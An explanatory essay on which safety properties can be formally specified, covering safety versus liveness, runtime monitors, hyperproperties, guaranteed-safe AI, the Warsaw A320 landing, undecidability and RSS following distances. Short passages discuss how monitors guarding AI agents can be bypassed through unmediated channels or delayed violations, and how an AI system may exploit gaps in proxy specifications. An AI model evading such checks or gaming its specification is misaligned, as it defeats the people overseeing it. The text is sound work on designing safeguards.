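# Which real-world safety properties can be stated formally, and which resist it

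## What a formal safety property is and what a proof of one covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it to software, aircraft controllers and medical devices, and some researchers now want the same kind of proof for AI systems. Such a proof needs an exact requirement, but much of what people ask of a safe system has never been stated exactly.

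Suppose a hospital requires that an infusion pump, which feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, never give more than 5 mg in any hour and never harm the patient. Anyone with a timed log of the doses could check the dose limit. The log isn't enough to check the ban on harm, because one would first have to decide what counts as harm (drowsiness? slow breathing that passed without consequence?) and whether the drug or the illness caused it. Two competent doctors might answer these questions differently.

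### Traces and specifications

The *state* of a system is a description of everything relevant about it at one moment. For the pump, this is the time, the doses so far, and whether the motor is running. A *trace* is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the system. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no condition on a state or an action, such as "the total over the last 60 minutes is at most 5 mg". The *threshold* is the number that separates acceptable from unacceptable, here 5 mg. A *formal specification* is a requirement written in a mathematical language, so that any recorded behaviour either meets it or does not.

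*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property as a set of traces. A program has the property if every trace it can produce belongs to the set. On this view, the dose limit is the set of all traces in which no 60-minute stretch contains more than 5 mg. "Never harms the patient" would also be a set of traces if someone could supply a rule for deciding which traces belong to it, but better proof techniques do not supply that rule.

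### Safety and liveness

The word "safety" has a narrow technical meaning in this field. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties of programs into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider later made the distinction exact:

- A property P is a *safety property* if every trace outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. The bad event happens at an identifiable step, and nothing afterwards undoes it.
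- A property P is a *liveness property* if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P. However long the good event has failed to come, it may still come.

The dose limit is a safety property. Once the total for some hour reaches 5.1 mg, the trace has permanently violated the limit, and the log up to that minute is enough to prove it. "After every press of the button, a dose eventually follows" is a liveness property. If the patient pressed the button three hours ago and no dose has come, the requirement has not yet been violated, because the dose may still arrive in the fourth hour.

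The distinction between safety and liveness depends on a property's logical form, not on how dangerous a failure would be. A limit of ten open windows in a text editor is a safety property. A pump that never delivers a drug the patient needs to stay alive may break only a liveness property. Most useful requirements mix the two, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The split is useful in practice because a safety property alone is often trivial to satisfy, as when an unplugged pump never exceeds a dose limit.

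Safety and liveness also need different proofs. The standard tool for proving safety is an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every possible step preserves. In Lamport's example, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds up to b of them, another takes messages out, and either may move next. He wanted to show that the number of messages in the buffer, n, always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. There are far too many possible orders of steps to test one by one, so he attached a condition to each point in each process. He then showed that the conditions hold at the start, that each step of a process leads to a point whose condition is true, and that no step of one process falsifies a condition attached to the other. The bound on n therefore holds in every trace, however long. Liveness proofs use what Alpern and Schneider call a well-foundedness argument, typically by identifying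 a quantity that falls with each step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of requests ahead in a queue.

### What a monitor can enforce

A property can be secured by a proof in advance or by a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks each action or state against the specification during operation and can block or override it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied the simplest kind, which observes each step of a run and terminates the run if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and operating-system access controls work this way. He showed that such a monitor can enforce safety properties and no others.

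The monitor has access to only one run, so each run must pass or fail the rule by itself. It has no information about future steps, so it cannot allow a violation that later steps might make up for, because the run might end first. If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps. Any rule it can enforce is therefore a safety property, which is a rule whose violations all show in a finite part of a single trace.

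Schneider's standard example is a rule that a program may not send a message after reading a file, which prevents it from leaking the contents. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves the monitor to the second state, where it permits anything except sending. The same rule would suit an AI agent with access to private documents and an email account.

Monitors of this kind cannot enforce every property. Suppose a seller must deliver a service after a customer pays. A monitor can block every other action by the seller after payment, but it cannot make delivery happen. The seller may do nothing, and no finite period of inaction proves that delivery will never come. Likewise, the pump's monitor can withhold a dose when the patient presses the button but cannot force one. Monitors that can also insert missing actions on the program's behalf, or suppress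 single actions and let the run continue, can enforce some properties that monitors without those powers cannot.

Stopping a run cannot enforce every safety property. "No user waits more than a set number of seconds" is a safety property, because the violation shows as soon as the time is up, but time keeps passing after a monitor halts the program. Schneider observes that the rule becomes enforceable if the limit counts execution steps instead of seconds, since halting the program stops its steps. That change would be worthless to a patient waiting in pain, so changing what a requirement measures to make it enforceable can defeat its purpose.

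### Properties that compare traces

Some requirements can be checked only by comparing a system's possible runs, or traces, with one another. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Hyperproperties* (2009), called such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. Their main example is confidentiality. In a system with secret and public users, *noninterference* requires that the secret users' commands have no effect on what the public users observe. To test this, one deletes the secret commands from a trace and checks whether the system could also have produced a trace without them that looks the same to the public users.

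A program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing arbitrarily, satisfies the policy that its possible outputs do not depend on the secret, because 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is. A restricted version that always outputs the secret bit leaks it completely, even though every run of that version was already a possible run of the original. Restricting a system's behaviour can therefore break a hyperproperty, such as this policy, though it can never break an ordinary trace property. Inspecting logs one at a time also cannot settle whether a system keeps secrets, because both programs can produce a log showing the output "1" but only the second violates the policy.

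Hyperproperties are still formal. A system's whole set of traces either satisfies noninterference or does not. The same is true of a requirement on an average, such as a mean response time below one second over all runs, where one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough. Engineers write requirements about events over time in temporal logics. Standard temporal logics refer to one path at a time, but *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) introduces two that can refer to several at once.

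A monitor that can only observe a run and stop it cannot enforce noninterference exactly, but it can enforce a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. That ban blocks the leak, but it also blocks harmless messages unrelated to the file. Schneider points out that stricter rules always prevent violations but can severely restrict what the system may do. In the limiting case, the rule permits no runs at all.

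### World model, specification, verifier

So far the properties have concerned the system's own states and actions. People usually care about what those actions do to the world, and here a proof needs another ingredient. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a structure for AI systems that carry quantitative guarantees. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
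- a *safety specification*, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof or a bound, open to outside checking, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A *guarantee* is a proof that the specification holds relative to the stated world model, or a proven bound on the probability that it does. Without a world model, one can only verify relations between inputs and outputs, such as "The controller never commands more than 5 mg in an hour." "The concentration of the drug in the patient's blood never passes a given level" relates inputs to outcomes, so proving it requires a description of how the body absorbs and clears the drug.

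Researchers have checked safety properties for models of an infusion pump alone and of a pump together with its patient. *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, by Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, starts from a generic reference model of a patient-controlled pump provided by the US Food and Drug Administration. It translates the model into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and checks its safety properties in that form. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems*, by Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues (2012), verifies a larger system that includes a model of the patient. In the set-up described in UPenn mLab's *Physiological Control Systems*, a sensor measures heart rate and blood oxygen, and a supervisor program reads the measurements and can send the pump a stop signal. The patient model uses the delivery rate to update the drug level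 in the body, which changes what the sensor reads. The proof about the whole loop covers more of what matters to the patient, but it also depends on more assumptions, since real patients may not respond as the model does.

Every guarantee about outcomes depends on its model in this way. If a nurse loads a cartridge five times as concentrated as the one in the model, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the patient receives 25 mg when the pump displays 5 mg. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate them. They also show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proven for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A pump that updates once a minute takes 1,440 steps a day, so the bound for one day is about 99.9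 per cent if ε is one in a million and about 87 per cent if ε is one in ten thousand. The value of ε has to come from evidence about pumps and patients, which the proof does not supply, and it is disputed whether anyone can obtain such evidence for open physical settings.

A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe if the specification is wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) separates *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A proof that the system keeps to the 5 mg limit is verification. A frail patient who has also taken a sedative may be in danger at 4 mg, which would be a failure of validation even though the proof is correct.

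Dalrymple and colleagues state that they use "safety" in the broader sense common in AI, meaning the most important requirements of correct behaviour, rather than in Alpern and Schneider's strict sense. Their specifications may include liveness properties, limits on probability and hyperproperties. They also rank ways of writing specifications on a scale that ends with a complete encoding of everything humans might want. Readers need to know which sense a "safety guarantee" uses, because a simple monitor can enforce only the strict kind.

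### Proving the model or checking its actions

Suppose now that an AI model chooses the doses. *The Singapore Consensus* defines an AI model as a program that turns inputs into outputs, and an AI system as one or more models together with other components, such as filters and interfaces. The hospital could try to prove that, for every possible input, the model never chooses doses totaling more than 5 mg in any hour. Or it could leave the model unchanged and put a small program between the model and the motor. This program would add up the last hour's doses and block any dose that would take the total over the limit.

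A proof about the model can in principle cover more properties than a monitor can enforce. The proof analyses the program before it runs, so it can use information about all possible runs, which a monitor never has, and it is not limited to safety properties. However, Dalrymple and colleagues concede that formal verification is often hard even for relatively simple programs and that AI systems bring problems of their own. If the check sits outside the model, the proof only has to cover a short piece of ordinary code, and the model can remain opaque. The guarantee then applies to the pump with its checker, and is lost if the same model is moved to a pump without one.

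The outside check works only if every effect the system can have passes through the point where the rule is enforced, a condition security engineers call *complete mediation*. The checker must also be isolated, so that the model cannot alter the checker's code or running total. This is manageable for a pump with one motor and one wire. Schneider warns that ordinary software may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the ban on sending after reading holds only if its definition of "send" includes them all. An AI agent that can write and run its own code has a great many ways to send a message.

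Blocking an action must also leave things in an acceptable condition. Refusing a dose usually does, at least for a while, but switching off a moving car's controller does not. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues call for a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state. The backup also needs a specification, which in their driving example is smaller than the main one and relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

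## How to test whether a safety property can be stated formally

A requirement can be stated exactly and still fail to support a guarantee. "The drug concentration in the patient's blood never exceeds a given limit" is exact, but a pump without a blood sensor cannot check it. Five questions help sort requirements. Asking them in order saves work, because a "no" usually makes the later questions pointless until someone changes the requirement or the system.

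1. Can the machine measure what the predicate refers to?
2. Is there an agreed threshold?
3. Does a violation show in a finite record?
4. Is there a trustworthy model linking the system's actions to the outcome?
5. Can the system always act so as to avoid a violation?

No single work sets out all these questions, so this list combines several sources. The question about measurement comes from *The meaning of requirements* by the software engineer Michael Jackson (1997). Jackson also asks whether any machine could satisfy a given requirement, and the question about avoiding violations is based on this. The questions about thresholds and models draw on Dalrymple and colleagues, who discuss vague predicates such as "harm" and make every guarantee relative to a world model. The question about finite records rests on Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property. Pérez-Acle (2026), in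 *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies a similar test to whole programs instead of single runs.

### The world and the machine

Jackson calls the programmed computer the *machine*, and the part of the world in which people observe and judge its effects the *environment*. (*Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, Verhoeff's (2003) compilation of extracts from Jackson's 1995 book, calls the environment the "application domain".) Requirements concern the environment. A passenger wants the lift to come to her floor and does not care about the bits in its controller. The machine and the environment meet only in *shared phenomena*, which are events and states that belong to both. In a lift, these include the motor switch and the floor sensors. The position of the lift car is not shared, so the machine has to work with it indirectly.

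Jackson therefore separates three statements:

- The *requirement* R is the condition in the environment that the customer wants.
- The *environment assertion* E describes what holds in the environment whatever the machine does. Engineers also call its contents domain assumptions.
- The *specification* S is a condition on shared phenomena alone, which a programmer can implement without knowing anything else about the environment.

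The three fit together when R can be deduced from E and S without further facts about the world, written E, S ⊢ R.

The numbers in this example come from Jackson's lift. Suppose R requires a rising car to stop within half an inch of the requested floor. S requires the software to switch the motor on upwards, wait for the floor's sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. Under E, the sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. The car therefore halts a quarter of an inch below the floor, and R holds. If wear lengthens the stopping distance to 12 inches, the car halts 3.75 inches above the floor, and R fails. The software still meets S, but E is no longer true.

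Jackson also wants every basic term in these statements to have a *designation*, a written rule for recognising the thing in the world that the term stands for. "Flight" makes a poor basic term for an airline system, because people disagree about whether a cancelled flight is a flight, or whether two planes can fly the same one. "Plane p lands at time t" is much better. He traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a missing designation. A valve was open, but the panel light that should have shown whether it was shut showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it. An infusion pump has the same weakness if its log records the doses that the software commanded. Their total equals the amount of drug delivered to the vein only if the tube has not leaked or come loose, which is a claim about the environment.

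### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives a second-by-second record of the landing and the conditions under which the software released the aircraft's braking devices.

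Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, and thrust reversers direct the engines' thrust forwards. Both are useful on the runway but dangerous in the air, so designers want them to work on the ground and only there. The software could not directly measure whether the aircraft was on the ground. It released the spoilers if the shock absorbers of both main landing gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. It released the reversers only if both shock absorbers were compressed.

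Earlier arrivals had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked right against a crosswind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. The recorder did not register the left leg as down until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, because the wings were still carrying too much of the aircraft's weight to compress both shock absorbers. The alternative condition did not help, because it also required both legs, and the tyres were probably sliding on water from the start. The spoilers were fully extended two seconds after the left leg registered, and the reversers reached full power three seconds after that. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

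In Jackson's terms, the specification S was the rule about load and wheel speed. The environment assertion E had two halves:

- If the load or wheel-speed condition holds, the aircraft is on the ground.
- If the aircraft is on the ground, the load or wheel-speed condition soon holds.

At Warsaw, the half of the safety property that required the spoilers to stay down in flight held, but the half that required them to release on landing failed for nine seconds. A proof that the software met S would have been correct but given no warning of the accident. The thresholds were also exact. A lower load threshold would have released the spoilers sooner but given weaker protection against releasing them in the air.

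The delay was only one of the causes. By a rough estimate, the aircraft would have stopped near the end of the runway if it had braked from its first touch at the average rate it later achieved, though water may have weakened the brakes more at higher speed. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause and the braking logic as a factor that affected their actions. The tailwind was 18 knots at touchdown, against a limit of 10, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The investigators found that the pilots could not override the lock, and recommended that Airbus study an emergency override. An override would make the ban on spoilers in flight depend on the pilots' judgement, and in this landing the bounce of the right leg had given them the false impression that both legs were down.

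### Specifying the whole car instead of its camera

The measurement problem is harder for machines that rely on cameras. A self-driving car should avoid pedestrians, but nobody can write a formula over pixel values that is true exactly when the picture contains a pedestrian. Some formal guarantees for the car may still be possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer by proposing to write a specification for the whole system, even where nobody can write one for a component. One of them, Sanjit Seshia, had advocated this approach earlier. The specification "The car never touches another object while moving" refers to positions and shapes in the world, so it doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian. Engineers can also use it to work out what the camera has to achieve. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs about 21 metres to stop. Its perception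 software must therefore report any stationary obstacle in its path before the car is within 21 metres of it. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist at that distance does no harm, provided the car brakes for both.

This makes the perception task smaller and more precise, but someone still has to show that the software performs it. Whether an obstacle is in the path is a fact about the road, and the software receives only an image. The proof about the car therefore shows that it does not hit an obstacle if perception reports every obstacle in time. That condition has the same role as the assumption about loaded shock absorbers at Warsaw, and only evidence from testing can support it.

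Such evidence is weaker than it may look. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of inferring, from a million miles driven without a test driver intervening, that a car probably fails less than once in a million miles. But a car that fails on average once per million miles would still complete such a run about 37 per cent of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, or three times the average distance between failures. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Adding a second sensor helps most if its failures are independent of the first's. Two independent detectors that each miss one obstacle in a thousand will both miss about one in a million, but heavy fog may blind a camera and a laser sensor together.

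### Whether people agree on the threshold

Some requirements, such as "keep a safe distance", name a quantity and lack only a number. Experts can study stopping distances and settle on one, even if they argue about it. "Harm", which Dalrymple and colleagues call a vague predicate, is harder to state formally because people disagree about what to measure as well as how much of it to allow. Theoretical definitions of harm exist, but that doesn't mean people accept them. Fairness has several exact definitions, and they conflict.

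A threshold also gives the system a point at which it has done enough. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude specifications with no upper limit on how well a system can satisfy them, because being able to satisfy a specification completely relieves the pressure to optimise further. Replacing "keep the risk as low as possible" with "keep the probability of a collision below one in ten million per hour" adds such a limit. They add that society should ideally choose these numbers by collective deliberation, which a proof can't replace.

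A common way to deal with a vague word is to replace it with a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the thing people care about. A hospital might use breathing rate as a proxy for harm from a painkiller. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may track human judgement well in normal conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The load on the shock absorbers was a proxy for being on the ground, and it failed in bad weather even though no system was optimising for it. An AI system that searches for the easiest way to meet its specification is likely to find such gaps far more often than bad weather would expose them.

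### Records, models and room to act

A liveness property fails the question about finite records, even if its terms are measurable. The usual fix is to add a deadline, for example when an assistant must eventually answer every request. Jackson gives two templates for the final specification of a machine. The first requires the machine to cause event e within time t whenever condition c is true, and the second requires it not to permit e whenever c is true. In both, the machine must control e and be able to evaluate c from the history of shared phenomena. A requirement that fits one of these templates is easy to check against a log, and the machine can satisfy it if the computer is fast enough.

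For requirements about outcomes, some world models can be trusted much more than others. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options. At the lowest level there is no explicit model, and the assumptions are hidden in the training data. Higher levels include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, then models that human experts have fully audited and models with a proven link to the laws of physics. At the top level, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. A cap on the doses a pump commands comes close to this.

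Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately by arguing that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety strategy relies on some assumptions about the world. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably must itself be using accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. This last argument is weaker than the others because it suggests only that an accurate model could exist, possibly inside an opaque neural network, but a guarantee needs a model that people can examine. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that for human behaviour there may be a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They propose that the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and that the proof be required to cover all of them.

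That remedy raises the question of whether the system can always avoid a violation. If the set includes a pedestrian who may step out one metre in front of a car at 50 km/h, the only policy that satisfies "never touches anyone" is to stay parked. The engineers must then narrow the assumptions about pedestrians or change what they require of the car. Formally, the system must have, in every permitted state, at least one action that leads to another permitted state, whatever the environment does within the limits of the model.

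Jackson describes a requirement that is easy to formalise but fails this test for lack of information. A customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out before reaching the requested floor. No machine can do this with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors cannot identify which passenger pressed what or who left. The remedy is to change the environment, perhaps by giving each passenger a card.

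A system can also lose the ability to prevent a violation long before the violation occurs. At Warsaw, "the aircraft stays on the runway" became false at 2,800 metres, but the remaining runway was already too short when the brakes began to work. To be useful, a monitor would have had to signal the need for a go-around while the aircraft could still climb away, not just detect the overrun.

### Four ways to resist

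When a property fails these tests, the remedy depends on why it failed. If nobody can *express* the property, as with a formula for "pedestrian" over pixels, the remedy is to specify a larger system or let a learned component stand in for the missing formula. If the property has an exact form but the machine cannot *observe* what it refers to, as with the passenger who leaves the lift, better sensors may solve the problem. If people do not *agree* on the property, as with harm, more mathematics will not help until they do.

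The remaining possibility is that no general procedure can *decide* whether a program has the property, even if the requirement has no other defect. For example, "the program never deletes the database" is exact, observable and uncontroversial, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the command, but no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it meets the requirement.

### What no general procedure can decide

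The basic reason is the halting problem. Suppose an algorithm D could determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. We could then write a program G that takes a program's code as input and uses D to check whether that program stops when run on its own code. G loops forever if D outputs "stops", and stops if D outputs "never stops". When G is run on its own code, D's output about G is therefore wrong, so no such algorithm exists.

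No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe, because that algorithm would also solve the halting problem. If we add an instruction to delete the database at the end of an otherwise harmless computation, the combined program is safe exactly when the computation never finishes. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it.

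Pérez-Acle works out what this means for a gatekeeper that must decide, from the code alone, whether a program written by an AI assistant may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitted programs and one for forbidden programs. Each entry must come with a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check. For a program that deletes the database, the certificate is the number of the step at which it does so. Three results bear on the choice of requirements:

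- For a ban on an operation, a rulebook can cover exactly the programs that break the ban, but none can cover exactly the programs that keep it.
- For "the output does not depend on a secret" and "every request eventually gets an answer", no rulebook can cover exactly the compliant programs or exactly the others.
- For visible behaviour in general, a complete rulebook exists only where a finite record settles the matter and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" passes this test.

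One of the paper's examples is a short program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. A longer rulebook doesn't solve the problem, because for any sound rulebook one can construct a safe program of about the same length that the rulebook leaves out. This program searches the rulebook for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the search never succeeds and the program stays safe.

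The proofs assume a programming language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory. They also assume that the requirement concerns visible behaviour and that every rule needs checkable evidence. They depend on each of these assumptions. With a time limit of T steps, for instance, the gatekeeper can decide everything by running the program for T steps. But any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs, because a program could run the checker on its own code and, if the answer came well before the limit, use the remaining steps to make it wrong. The finite memory of real computers helps little, because a machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states.

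These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle notes that they don't give the probability that a deployed agent will cause harm. Most of the components are classical, and the paper's main contribution is how it combines them. In a simulation of 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running each program for only eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, while tests of 128 steps or more missed none among programs of any length. Violations in random programs rarely come late, but an author trying to get past the checker can delay a violation beyond any fixed number of test steps.

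The usual response to undecidability is a conservative rule, which admits only programs it can show to be safe and therefore rejects some safe ones. For example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, rejects any program it cannot prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires authors to supply a safety proof with each program. Pérez-Acle gives the exact condition for a conservative rule to work. If O is the set of programs the rule must admit and P is the set of all permitted programs, there must be a checkable set A with O ⊆ A ⊆ P. A may include or omit any program in P that is not in O.

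A conservative rule can cause problems by rejecting safe cases. In small exhaustive models, Pérez-Acle tried a rule that rejects every program containing the forbidden operation, even in a part that never runs. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five. For code, a false rejection usually means the programmer rewrites the program. The A320's braking logic was also conservative. It released the spoilers only on strong evidence of a landing, and when it wrongly rejected a real one, the aircraft lost nine seconds of braking. Before relying on such a rule, engineers need to know what happens when it rejects something safe.

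### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues arrange ways of specifying safety on a scale from 0 to 7, according to how much safety each would provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no safety specification.
- Level 1: human judges assess safety by intuition and preference.
- Level 2: the specification is in natural language, and an opaque AI system interprets it.
- Level 3: people write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
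- Level 4: the top level is a logical formula, but neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts in it.
- Level 5: AI systems write the specification in parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: people write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise.
- Level 7: the specification encodes everything humans might want in every context.

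The limit of 5 mg in any hour belongs at Level 3. It covers one narrow danger, but anyone can read the formula and the pump can enforce it.

"The car gives every pedestrian at least one metre of clearance" fits Level 4. Checking the distance takes ordinary arithmetic, but a neural network decides which objects count as pedestrians, so its errors become part of the specification. If the network does not recognise someone in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, the car can pass them at half a metre and still satisfy the formula. Replacing "pedestrian" with "any solid object" moves the requirement towards Level 3, though the car may then stop behind a parked bicycle on a narrow street instead of passing it.

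"The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is at Level 2 if a second AI model reads the rule and judges each answer, or at Level 1 if people do the judging. To reach Level 6, someone would have to define harm and model in detail what happens after a person follows the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This avoids the need to predict the outcome, but it requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs, which is difficult for opaque models.

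Another option is to learn the definition from examples of human judgement, but the examples may fit more than one definition. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data, even in unlimited amounts, are not enough to identify a single set of preferences. Two learned definitions of harm could both fit every example collected so far, but only one might classify the next piece of advice as harmful.

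## Limits on position, distance and speed

Limits on where a machine may be and how fast it may move are the easiest safety properties to state formally. Sensors can measure position and speed, and the laws of motion provide an undisputed world model. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s travels 40 metres before it stops. A collision also happens at an identifiable moment, so a ban on collisions is a safety property in the strict sense. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, note that aircraft collision avoidance became a favourite test case for verification partly because "no collisions" is such a clear specification. The hard parts are choosing the numbers and predicting what other drivers and pilots will do.

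### Room to brake

An *envelope* is a set of states that the system must not leave. A controller can use an envelope only if the system can stay inside it from every state it contains. For a car approaching a wall, the set of all states in which the car has not yet hit the wall does not qualify, because it includes a car one metre from the wall at 20 m/s, which no brakes can stop in time. If the brakes can deliver a deceleration b, a car moving at speed v must be at least v²/(2b) from the wall. With b = 5 m/s², this distance is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 160 metres at 40 m/s.

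The controller also needs time to act. If it checks the car's position every half second, a car at 20 m/s can travel another 10 metres before the brakes come on, so the car needs 50 metres to stop instead of 40. Once the envelope includes this extra distance, the proof is an invariant argument like Lamport's. The car starts inside the envelope, and braking in time keeps it there from every state inside.

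The proof does not depend on how the car chooses its actions in the middle of the envelope. The forum post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* uses this to answer the objection that nobody can verify a neural network that drives. In one arrangement it describes, the network drives and a small piece of verified code restricts its outputs. The post concedes that this does not make the network a good driver.

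### The safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), to account for the risk that a car ahead brakes without warning. The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and wanted a formal model because test mileage could not give them the assurance they sought. Showing a fatality rate of one in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the count would restart after every change to the planning software.

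RSS does not require that the car never be in an accident, because a car with others on all sides can do nothing to stop a neighbour from swerving into it. RSS requires instead that the car never cause an accident. It offers a mathematical interpretation of the *duty of care* in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The model formalises five rules:

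1. Never run into the back of another car.
2. Change lanes without endangering the cars already there.
3. Having priority does not entitle a car to force its way through.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that can be prevented without causing a different one.

The first rule leads to a minimum following distance. Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. In the worst case the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may even be accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. Three distances matter:

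- During the response time, the rear car covers at most v_r ρ + ½ a ρ², where a is its greatest acceleration.
- It is then moving at v_r + aρ, and needs (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) to stop. Here b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply.
- The front car covers v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops, where b_max is the hardest braking the model allows it.

The rear car must have room for the first two distances, but the third reduces the gap it needs, because the front car also moves forward while braking. The minimum safe distance is therefore

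d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, although they could in principle touch earlier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that b_min is smaller than b_max. Under this assumption, once the cars reach equal speeds, the front car becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or at the end.

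The rest of the proof is an induction over time. Whenever the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must keep its acceleration to at most a for the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stopped car must not move off while the gap is too small. No collision can occur during such an episode, and none can occur between episodes because the gap is then safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program decisions with continuous motion. It also compiles the model into Python code and derives monitors that measure how closely a simulated car matches the model.

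In traffic, the car applies the rule to each neighbouring vehicle separately and keeps to the strictest resulting limit on its acceleration. This works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead and a fast one behind would have to brake and speed up at the same time.

### The same formula with different brakes

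Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The safe following distance depends heavily on how hard the rear car can be relied on to brake.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response time | 31 m | 31 m |
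| Rear car's braking distance from 32 m/s | 128 m | 85.3 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 102.75 m | 60.1 m |

Both answers are exact, and the proof is equally valid for both. If a car follows at 60 metres on a wet road and can brake at only 4 m/s², in the worst case it hits the stopped car ahead at about 18 m/s, or 66 km/h. Following at 103 metres would avoid this but would cut the lane's capacity from about 1,660 cars an hour to about 1,000, assuming cars are 5 metres long and all keep exactly the required distance.

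The assumption about the front car's braking is a similar choice. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the distance in the second column rises from 60 to 71 metres, and a rear car that kept to 60 could hit it at about 42 km/h. The rear car cannot measure how good the front car's brakes are, so keeping a distance that is safe whatever the front car's brakes would mean setting b_max to infinity and treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. The distance would then be 116 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that such defensive driving does not allow a normal flow of traffic.

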